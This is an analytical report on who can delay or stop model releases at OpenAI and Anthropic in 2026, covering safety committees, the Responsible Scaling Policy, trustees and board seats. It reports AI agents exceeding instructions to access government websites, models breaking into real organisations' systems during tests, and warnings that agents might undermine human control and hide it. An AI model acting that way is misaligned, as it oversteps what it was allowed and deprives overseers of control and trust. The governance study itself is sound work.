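In late September OpenAI disclosed that agents had again exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing US government websites without authorisation. It paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). OpenAI did not say who had to be confident, so outsiders could not tell whether the SSC had to agree before training resumed.

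On 28 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said this was because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. It persisted better than earlier models when a task became difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within bounds. Beaumont attributed the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised.

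This is the clearest account of any of the 2026 decisions. Researchers objected, the model fell short of an internal standard, and a named manager explained why, but neither article mentions a director. Jain did not say who set the standard or who made the final decision, so the SSC could have been involved in either.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

While these decisions were under way, OpenAI was reorganising the staff on whom the SSC relies for evidence. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced his departure in July. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), relaying a *Wired* report, described a memo in which Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Glaese, as vice-president of research and safety. Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. Chen also wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster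 and that release cycles were much shorter.

The *Financial Times* then reported that at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) repeated the claim in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* on 17 August and added OpenAI's denial the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told her. The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Constantin acknowledged that she should have asked for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

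Both sides say that senior staff are now each in charge of a subject, but they disagree over whether those people still make up a team. Chen said that integrating safety with model development would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. That may well be right, since someone who joins a project at the start can change more than someone who reviews it at the end. But when safety staff report to the head of research, their manager is also responsible for getting models finished. Dividing the subjects may also make it harder for the SSC to get one overall assessment from someone whose job is to give it.

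OpenAI did not mention the SSC in the reply that Constantin quoted. If the committee's approval right covers the company's safety processes, moving the people who assess catastrophic risk looks like a change it should have voted on.

### Christiano's statement

Paul Christiano joined the SSC on 9 September, six days after the Astra release, and published a statement the same day. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry as a whole was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these figures were his own judgment rather than a model's output. He argued that companies may soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress enormously, while still training agents to maximize reward. Such agents might learn to undermine human control and hide that they had done so.

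People who join a board rarely describe its company publicly in these terms. OpenAI's leadership did not oppose the appointment. Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, praised Christiano's technical judgment in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, which called Christiano an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. Christiano will keep his advisory post at the US government's AI standards centre, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

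Christiano wrote little about what the SSC could make the company do. He described its role as overseeing risk management and his own as offering "expertise and assistance". He was encouraged that the other members and the company's leaders took the risks seriously. He listed slowing development among the steps a developer could take, but did not say whether the committee could order it.

He also asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can partly apply that standard to the company, because they can see that it withheld a model, but not to the committee he was joining, whose votes and objections are secret.

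The September pause and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra both came within three weeks of his arrival. He may deserve some of the credit, but the new incidents and the researchers' objections would explain both decisions without him.

### Three readings of 2026

The SSC may have acted. Kolter's two delays show that, before the summer, it was willing to hold up a release. If its approval right covers individual launches, it must have agreed to Astra before 3 September. OpenAI's silence is only weak evidence that the committee did not act. The company could have gained by telling its critics that independent directors had intervened, but the committee keeps its work confidential even when disclosure would make it look good.

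Management may instead have withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra on its own because it expected the SSC to reject the model and wanted to avoid a recorded defeat. Jain would have given the same statement in that case. The committee would then have influenced the outcome without meeting. This kind of influence depends on managers believing that the directors would refuse, and the earlier delays would have made that easier to believe.

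The SSC may also have played no part in some of these decisions. Management had enough reasons of its own, since OpenAI had just lost control of its agents, its researchers were worried, and Altman was publicly calling for a slower pace. The day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to SmarterX, more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories had signed a statement in favour of slowing down. Part of the industry's workforce was therefore pushing management towards caution, whereas OpenAI's staff had backed management against the board in 2023.

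The SSC probably had a say in the release of Astra, given its written powers and Kolter's testimony. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra could fit any of the three readings. There is no direct evidence that the committee was involved in the two training pauses, and its powers may not extend to training.

It matters which reading is right, even though the models stayed on hold either way. Management announced the restraint in every decision that became public in 2026, so none of them shows what would happen if Altman wanted to release a model and the SSC refused. The two delays Kolter testified about may have involved such a disagreement, but he did not say whether management had resisted. The only open conflict between OpenAI's directors and its chief executive was in 2023, and the directors lost.

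California's lawsuit could reveal more about what the board did. The state has sued the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company, so its lawyers can demand evidence about the Foundation's conduct, probably including the SSC's minutes. A settlement could end the case before any minutes became public. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with misaligned models and that the state was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory had found. The outside assessors who signed agreements with OpenAI in November are less likely to reveal what the board did, because they will study the models and their safeguards. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro. It could find that a safeguard had failed without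 learning which directors, if any, had agreed to rely on it.

A stock market listing might also force some disclosure. Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* reported in June 2026 that the company had confidentially submitted a draft of its registration statement, which contains the prospectus for investors. OpenAI must make that filing public at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares, and does not appear to have done so by mid-November. Investors would want to know whether a committee that must ignore their financial interests can delay the company's main product. The prospectus may therefore have to explain the SSC's approval right more precisely than OpenAI has so far, though it need not reveal how the committee voted on Astra.

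## Anthropic: what the Responsible Scaling Policy gives the board and the trust

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide together on releases. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) usually learn of these decisions afterwards. They have to agree to a decision only when Anthropic justifies a serious risk largely by pointing to what its rivals already do. The trust can ask for an outside review of the company's risk assessments, but by August 2026 it had not done so.

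These rights come from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic first published in September 2023 and rewrote in February 2026. The latest version appears to be Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July.

### Who decides what

The RSP now centres on Risk Reports. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a report on the dangers of its models, the protections against them and the reasons for carrying on. They ask colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, to find weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the RSO then approve the report and decide any development or release plans that depend on it. They must then promptly send their decisions, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the trust. The feedback helps directors see where the company's own staff found the argument weak.

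Anthropic does not write a Risk Report for every model. If it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of that model. For a riskier model that only its own staff use, it has 30 days to publish the analysis. The board and the trust have no assigned role in either case.

| Decision | Chief executive | RSO | Board | LTBT |
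|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | Decides with the RSO | Approves relevant development and release decisions | No assigned right | Regular briefings, no vote |
| Ordinary Risk Report | Approves | Approves | Informed afterwards | Informed afterwards |
| Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role | Approves | Approves | Must approve | Must approve |
| Change to the RSP | Proposes | Proposes | Approves | Consulted |
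| Reported noncompliance | No assigned part | Receives and handles reports | Quarterly updates, and prompt notice of serious confirmed cases | No assigned right |

The RSO is a member of staff, so both people who decide on an ordinary release are managers. The RSP has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The board could still stop a launch under its general authority over the company, but nothing in the policy ensures that the board hears about the launch beforehand.

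Directors have firmer rights when staff report that Anthropic has broken the policy. Employees can report anonymously, and they can choose to report to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any confirmed report that involves a material safety risk. At least one director must be among the recipients of any complaint about the RSO. The RSP gives the trust none of these rights. Anthropic may tell the public about a serious case but does not have to.

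### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a developer adds, given what its rivals already do. Suppose three companies sell models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and a fourth company has a model with the same ability. The fourth model is very dangerous in absolute terms, but releasing it may add little risk because the amateur can already use the other three. The fourth company could reasonably argue that holding back would hurt it a great deal and protect almost nobody.

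But each of the other three can argue the same way, and then none of them has a reason to improve its protections. The argument also depends on how dangerous the rivals' models are, which managers can only estimate from outside and have a commercial interest in overestimating. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund saw a similar danger in the old policy. It let Anthropic lower its protections if rivals had weaker ones, which gave the company an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when it wasn't. Requiring the consent of people outside management therefore makes sense, especially that of trustees who do not profit if the model sells.

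If Anthropic concludes that the risk from the industry's models is high, and justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds, its Risk Report must compare its models and protections with its competitors', describe the benefits of continuing, and explain what the company has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must each explicitly approve the report.

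The effect of this wording depends largely on how management applies it. An argument can matter "partly" without playing a major role, and the RSO decides how to interpret the policy. The board and the trust also approve periodic reports rather than individual launches. If Anthropic wanted to release a model on marginal grounds two months before the next report, it is unclear whether the directors and trustees would have to agree before the launch or could do so afterwards. The RSP also does not specify what Anthropic must do with models already in use if either body refuses.

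### What version 3.2 gave the trust

At first, version 3 of the RSP required an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a "highly capable" model and Anthropic had removed so much from the public version that an outside researcher could not properly judge its conclusions. To meet Anthropic's threshold for "highly capable", AI would have to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or be the likely reason that AI progress had doubled in speed. Williams and Freund objected that under such narrow conditions Anthropic would mostly be assessing its own work.

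Version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, partly answered them. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust can now request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report without special grounds, and must approve the reviewers. It now also receives regular briefings on training, tests of dangerous capabilities, protections and risk analyses, so the trustees may hear about a model well before it is released.

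The trustees' right to approve reviewers matters because management could otherwise choose a friendly one. Reviewers must have expertise in testing dangerous capabilities and must not depend on Anthropic's approval for their success. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Management proposes reviewers and also consults the board, but the trustees can reject every candidate.

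A reviewer gets a nearly complete report, with cuts only for legal reasons, within a week of the board and the trust receiving theirs. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive and the RSO have normally approved the report by then, so the reviewer's objections could arrive more than a month after the decision. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the review before the board and the trust look at the report, but it has not committed to that. The reviewer cannot block anything. The trust may also ask for a private review, which could help the trustees but would not inform the public.

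### Gains and losses since version 2.2

Directors have lost some early warning of model launches. Under version 2.0, published by Anthropic (2024), the chief executive and the RSO had to share a decision to deploy a newly assessed model with the board and the trust "before moving forward". They also had to send the report on the model's capabilities and any feedback. Anthropic's changelog lists no change to this rule in versions 2.1 or 2.2, so it probably applied until February 2026. The rule only entitled directors to be informed, but it gave them a chance to call a meeting before the launch. They now receive notice after management approves a Risk Report, which may be months after a model's release. Williams and Freund did not discuss this change, although it may matter more to the board than some they did discuss.

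The board had already given up a stronger right in October 2024. Under the first RSP, it approved the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance. Anthropic dropped this step because its best tests changed too often for the board to keep approving them. This is a fair practical reason, since directors asked to approve a test every few weeks would soon approve whatever staff proposed.

In return, the board and the trust now receive more information. Risk Reports cover the dangers of Anthropic's models as a whole, including some that it uses only internally. In them, Anthropic must also assess whether its decisions to deploy such models between reports still look reasonable. The approval right over marginal risk and the trust's power to call in reviewers are also new. So the trust gained more than the board did, but both lost the chance to see a deployment decision before it took effect.

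### Dropping the pause commitment

The February rewrite was the biggest decision yet made under the RSP, because it removed the promise on which the policy's reputation rested. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3 contains no such general commitment.

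Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations involving a highly capable model. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same.

Anthropic's main reason was that a company cannot keep the world safe by stopping alone. If it paused and less careful developers went on, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund gave another reason, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could trigger expensive protections or even a halt.

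Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company had broken promises that people had relied on for important decisions, and had made it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. He still credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly before it needed to use it. Williams and Freund worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argued that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a Risk Report in which the company admits to high risk and justifies a release anyway will not cause the same alarm.

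How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the old promise was. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, the company could do so if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund were therefore less troubled than other critics, and had never thought a pause likely. But they noted that many people believed the promise was binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them. Even a promise with a wide exception is useful to a director, who can ask management to show that the exception applies.

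Under the rule in force at the time, the board approved changes to the RSP in consultation with the trust, so the directors must have agreed to this change if Anthropic followed its own policy. Williams and Freund reported that Holden Karnofsky led the drafting, but neither they nor The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported how the directors voted or what the trustees advised. The trustees may have supported the change, or they may have objected and been ignored.

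The trust has less power over the policy than over individual Risk Reports, when it should have more. It can refuse to approve a Risk Report that relies on marginal risk, but it only has a right to be consulted on changes to the policy that gives it this power. If the trust blocked a report, the board could remove the approval requirement from the policy, and the new version could take effect the day Anthropic published it. To prevent that, the trust would have to rely on the directors it elects.

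In a second post under the same title, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company. He still counted the power of senior managers, the board and the trust to veto big advances among the most important commitments. The board and the trust have that power only in marginal-risk cases. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could easily have gone further by requiring the board's sign-off before it deployed any model above a certain capability level. The changelog shows no such requirement in the four versions that followed.

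### Signs of influence in 2026

The board has most clearly had occasion to use its power to approve changes to the RSP. Versions 3.1 to 3.4 came out between April and July 2026, and each needed the board's approval. Three of the four changed thresholds. Version 3.1 redefined the threshold for automated AI research, mostly to clarify it, though Anthropic acknowledged some substantive changes.

Version 3.3 narrowed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It had covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that in August Anthropic judged that its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The models might well have met the old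 one. Anthropic said it made the change to follow the threat more closely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepted the new wording as a reasonable main scenario, but worried about ignoring other routes to a weapon. He also argued that a developer should need far better grounds than it now does to relax a rule that a model is about to test.

Version 3.4 clarified that Anthropic would not consider its AI research threshold crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Because the same threshold defines a highly capable model, this also limits when Anthropic must have a heavily redacted report reviewed. The board's approval of versions 3.3 and 3.4 may therefore have affected outcomes by making the rules less likely to apply. There is no sign that directors asked for stricter wording, though they could have done so before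 anyone outside saw a draft.

There is less evidence that either body used its rights over Risk Reports. Anthropic published its second report, which is 186 pages long, on 14 August. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the four risk ratings rose, but neither went above "low". With these ratings, Anthropic probably did not need the marginal argument, so the joint approval right may never have applied.

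The trust had better reason to ask for an outside review. Anthropic disclosed in the report that it had missed a gap in its safety filters for eleven months. It also cited recent security incidents in raising its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The trust had been able to request a review since April but had not done so. Mowshowitz wrote that if he were a trustee, he would request one next time at the latest. The trustees may have been satisfied with their briefings, or may have preferred to wait for Anthropic and METR's planned separate review of the incidents.

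In those incidents, Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed past runs after the attack on Hugging Face, so management could not have warned the trustees and directors earlier.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. The company stopped external cyber tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) for several weeks. The RSP required neither step. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has stated explicitly that it may pause whenever it thinks fit.

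Anthropic used that freedom again on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, according to its *Announcements*. The day after that release, it began presenting its planned stock market listing to investors.

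Amodei probably spoke to the directors before stopping releases at such a moment. But the RSP let him and the RSO decide without the board, so outsiders cannot tell what part it played, as with OpenAI's pauses. The pause weakens one criticism of the February change, since Anthropic stopped without a written commitment to do so, though the lack of a commitment also leaves it free to resume releases.

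### What outsiders can read

Anthropic publishes every version of the RSP with a list of changes, so anyone can see when the board or the trust gains or loses a right. It also publishes its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding, and reports which goals it has finished or changed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, ahead of the deadline, the company met a goal for testing its own protections against biological weapons. The board and the trust also receive the roadmap, but the RSP does not give them a vote on changes to it.

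The Risk Reports contain much more, but with gaps. Anthropic may remove material for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or because publishing it could help someone cause harm. It must acknowledge each removal and tries to explain it briefly. The February 2026 report's contents list includes an appendix that Anthropic withheld completely. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has a redacted incident and includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, which is hardly independent.

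Some of Anthropic's staff can check the redactions, because at least 200 employees must receive the full report. Before July, everyone with regular clearance received it. Anthropic may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. An employee who thought a redaction hid something important could therefore say so, as long as they did not reveal the confidential material.

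METR provided the best outside check so far. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of the February report, is based on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Readers of the public report could have suspected this, but they could not have ruled out that the missing passages provided the support. There is no public sign that the board or the trust made Anthropic reconsider anything as a result.

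Outsiders learn much less about the board and the trust themselves. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary by the trust, and Anthropic says the trustees advise the board and management on critical decisions. But the RSP does not require the company to publish that advice, the board's votes, the quarterly updates on noncompliance or the results of a private review. The office of US Representative Casar has also had trouble getting answers. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about the test incidents, the office complained that the company had not fully answered whether anyone had warned it beforehand, or whether the three break-ins it found in 141,006 test runs were the only ones.

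## Anthropic: who chooses the directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects three of Anthropic's seven directors outright. It also nominates a fourth, but the founders can apparently veto that choice. If the trust and the founders disagreed about a dangerous release, the fourth director would probably settle the dispute.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes this structure to investors. Anthropic amended the filing in November, and Financer's *Anthropic IPO* dates the final prospectus to 18 November. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, which valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion. The buyers got a share of the company's profits but almost no say in who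 sits on its board.

### The trust and its trustees

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. According to the S-1, the trust's purpose is to help ensure that the company responsibly balances the interests a public benefit corporation (PBC) must weigh. Anthropic's stated public purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The trustees elect directors, advise the board and management, and have some rights over Risk Reports, but they do not run the company.

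The trust's power over the board comes from a single Class T share, which lets the trust elect and remove the "Class T directors" but generally carries no other vote. The trustees earn nothing from the share and cannot sell it, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which summarises an Associated Press report. They therefore have no money at stake when deciding whether a director has been too lenient about a profitable model.

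Parallax's *The Trust*, an anonymous blog post, reports that the trustees choose one another, hold no equity and draw no salary. If so, the trust fills its seats much as the OpenAI Foundation's board does. This keeps founders and investors from packing it with allies, but it also means nobody outside can replace trustees who have grown too close to management or stopped paying attention.

The trust seems to have filled its last seat only days before the S-1. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported on 21 October that the physicist Christopher Stubbs had joined. The other trustees appear to be Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Paul Christiano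 was a trustee in 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. He now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

### Nearly three years to a majority

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

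In December 2023 the trust still elected only one director. It appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025. Parallax dates the trust's majority to 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. That date is somewhat uncertain, because Parallax calls Narasimhan the trust's fourth director but names only two others, Hastings and Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent. The unnamed director may be Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House.

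Anthropic therefore kept its four-year promise. But if Parallax has the date right, directors chosen by the trust were still a minority when the biggest decision yet made under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect in February 2026. That decision, which needed the board's approval, removed the general pause commitment.

Those who had hoped the trust would protect the policy were relying on a power it did not yet fully have. Introducing that power gradually was a reasonable way to test an unfamiliar body, since bad trustees could have badly damaged a young company. It also meant that Anthropic could cite the trust as a safeguard for years before the trust could outvote anyone.

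### The founders' share and the seven seats

Just before the listing, Anthropic issued another special share, Class F, to Founder LLC. The LLC's members are the seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board. The Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of every director except the Class T directors.

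If Anthropic issues more shares, the weight of the founders' share adjusts to keep its percentage of the general vote the same, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Everyone else combined can therefore hold at most 49.9% of that vote while the arrangement lasts. Members of the public buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. Class N shares, which Anthropic created mainly for its business partners, normally have none. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price, but any Class N shares they hold give them no general vote.

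The continuing founders jointly control the Class F share. Each has one vote on how to use it, and a majority usually decides, though some decisions require more. So Dario Amodei usually needs the support of three of the other six. If the founders cannot reach a majority, their share generally follows the split among Class A shareholders, provided enough of them vote. An ordinary investor's vote therefore matters most when the founders disagree.

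Sources differ on how many seats the trust controls. The S-1's cover says that Class T directors will make up a majority of the board, and The Tech Portal puts their number at four of seven. According to Head Topics' summary of the Associated Press report, the trust elects three directors, other shareholders elect three, and the trust nominates the seventh. The board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, must consent to the seventh director's appointment or removal.

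The accounts are consistent if the seventh director is also a Class T director. The cover allows for this, since the trust only "generally" has authority to elect and remove the directors in that class. On this reading, the board is as follows.

| Seats | Who chooses the director | Who can remove the director |
|---|---|---|
| Three | LTBT | LTBT |
| Three | Shareholders generally, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes | Shareholders generally, on the same terms |
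| One | LTBT nominates, and the nominating committee must consent | LTBT, if the nominating committee consents |

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect a majority of its board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the nominating committee. She can therefore help decide whom the trust may put in the seventh seat.

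### If the trust wanted a new chief executive

Suppose Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a model whose protections the trustees consider dangerously weak. The trustees conclude that Anthropic needs a different chief executive, but all seven founders support Amodei.

The trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's CEO. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap so in 2023, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the prospectus. The board can dismiss him, so the trustees have to act through it.

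If all seven directors attend the meeting, four must vote to dismiss Dario Amodei. If the trust's three directors vote yes and the three in the seats that shareholders fill, presumably including Dario and Daniela Amodei, vote no, the seventh director decides. He keeps his job unless she votes yes, so an abstention has the same effect as a no vote.

One of the three directors the trust elects might refuse to vote as the trustees want. Directors owe their duties to the company, and a director could honestly believe that the trustees have misjudged the model. The trust can remove that director and elect someone who agrees with the trustees, and the board can then vote again. The founders cannot prevent this because Class F shares carry no vote on those seats.

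The trust cannot remove the seventh director, because a committee controlled by the founders would refuse its consent, and the founders cannot easily remove her either. Once seated, she is probably the most secure person on the board, so the two sides compete mainly over her nomination. The founders can reject anyone who looks likely to turn on the chief executive, and the trust can decline to nominate a friend of the founders. If neither side gives way, the seat stays empty, the other six directors split evenly, and Amodei remains in office.

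The trust cannot fill all four seats freely because it needs the committee's consent, so the result is closer to a stalemate than to control by the trust. Without that requirement, the trust could replace any director who wavered until it had four votes, and could then in effect remove the chief executive at will.

If the board is deadlocked over the chief executive, he benefits, because the release decision stays with him and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The trust would benefit from a deadlock when management needs the board's approval. For example, if the founders wanted to weaken the RSP and the trust's three directors objected, the founders would need the seventh vote. The trust's directors may therefore be able to block changes on which the trust itself has no vote.

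The trustees also have little time to act. They receive regular briefings, but replacing a director and calling two meetings could easily take longer than a launch. In 2023 Anthropic gave the holders of Class T stock a right to advance notice of certain important board actions, but that may not help with a release, which is seldom a board action.

### Who can overrule the trust

If the seventh director voted against Amodei, the founders could use Class F to replace directors in the three seats it covers, but those directors would already be on their side. To reverse the decision, the founders would have to win over the seventh director or change the trust's powers.

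*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on the AI Lab Watch blog, pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. It argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything Anthropic's shareholders disliked. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but found that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust.

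The listing changed who could assemble such a majority. Outside investors have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so if the founders' share counts in a vote to end the trust, investors cannot end it against the founders' wishes. The founders cannot end it alone either, because their 50.1% is only a bare majority. If the threshold were two-thirds of all votes, for instance, they would need about a third of the remaining votes. Some of these would come from the roughly 1.7 billion Class A shares that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists under the founders' names.

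The founders seem to need the support of Anthropic's employees to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the two groups together can do so. Employees other than the co-founders have their own class of stock, Class E, which has no financial value and votes only on certain limited matters, probably including the trust's powers. Neither the S-1's cover nor Mowshowitz's list of takeaways gives the percentage required for an override. Needing most of the staff would be a serious obstacle for the founders, but needing a small fraction would not.

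Anthropic's employees could apparently have a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's could only threaten to leave in 2023. This is probably an improvement, because a vote takes time and gives the trustees a chance to explain themselves, which OpenAI's directors failed to do. Trustees who expected a staff vote would also have good reason to prepare their case before acting against a chief executive.

Anthropic's employees may also side with the trust more readily than OpenAI's employees sided with their board, since some of them will know how dangerous the model is. But they work for the founders, and many own shares. According to The Tech Portal, employees who are not founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. They would not want a crisis to lower the share price. Trustees who doubted they could win such a vote might never use their power.

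The balance will shift if enough founders leave. Libnanews reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Class A shareholders would then fill the founders' three seats, and the trust would keep its own seats as long as Class T existed. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

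Even after the founders' share is gone, investors would not gain control quickly. The board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, and shareholders would elect only some of the directors each year. This would slow an honest reformer as much as a hostile buyer. The change would also affect the seventh seat, because the founders would no longer have the votes to keep their allies on the board, which appoints the nominating committee.

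Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust. According to KSL, if someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission acquired the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. But that safeguard would depend on directors whom the new holder could elect and remove.

### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and according to KSL its two members are Narasimhan and Liddell. Anthropic does not appear to have published a charter for it. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee must see a model before release, or whether it can do anything more than ask questions.

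It probably cannot stop a release by itself. The board could have delegated the power to halt launches to it, but Anthropic would have had good reason to publicize that. OpenAI's SSC is formally in a stronger position because of the company's agreements with two states. Anthropic has no known agreement of that kind.

The two members could still take an objection to the full board, where they would need two more votes, which Hastings and Jay Kreps could supply. Those four directors could order management to hold a model back without dismissing anybody, and without any founder's support. A director who fears the turmoil of replacing the chief executive might readily vote for three more weeks of tests. The committee could therefore matter more than its size suggests, provided management tells it about a launch in time.

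Narasimhan is well suited to part of this work. Anthropic notes that he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. In his industry, a company must satisfy a regulator that a product is safe before selling it, which is close to the standard many critics want for AI. But he also runs a very large company. Neither he nor Liddell is known for technical work on AI, whereas two of the five members of OpenAI's committee specialise in machine learning. Narasimhan and Liddell will depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to interpret test results, unless the board pays for independent advice.

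### Investors, founders and the public

Anthropic's argument for this structure starts with the pressure shareholders can put on a board. At Anthropic, outside investors cannot remove directors on their own, however much money a delayed model costs them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the filing's description of the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Anthropic also warns in the filing that the structure may lead to decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests, even in the long term.

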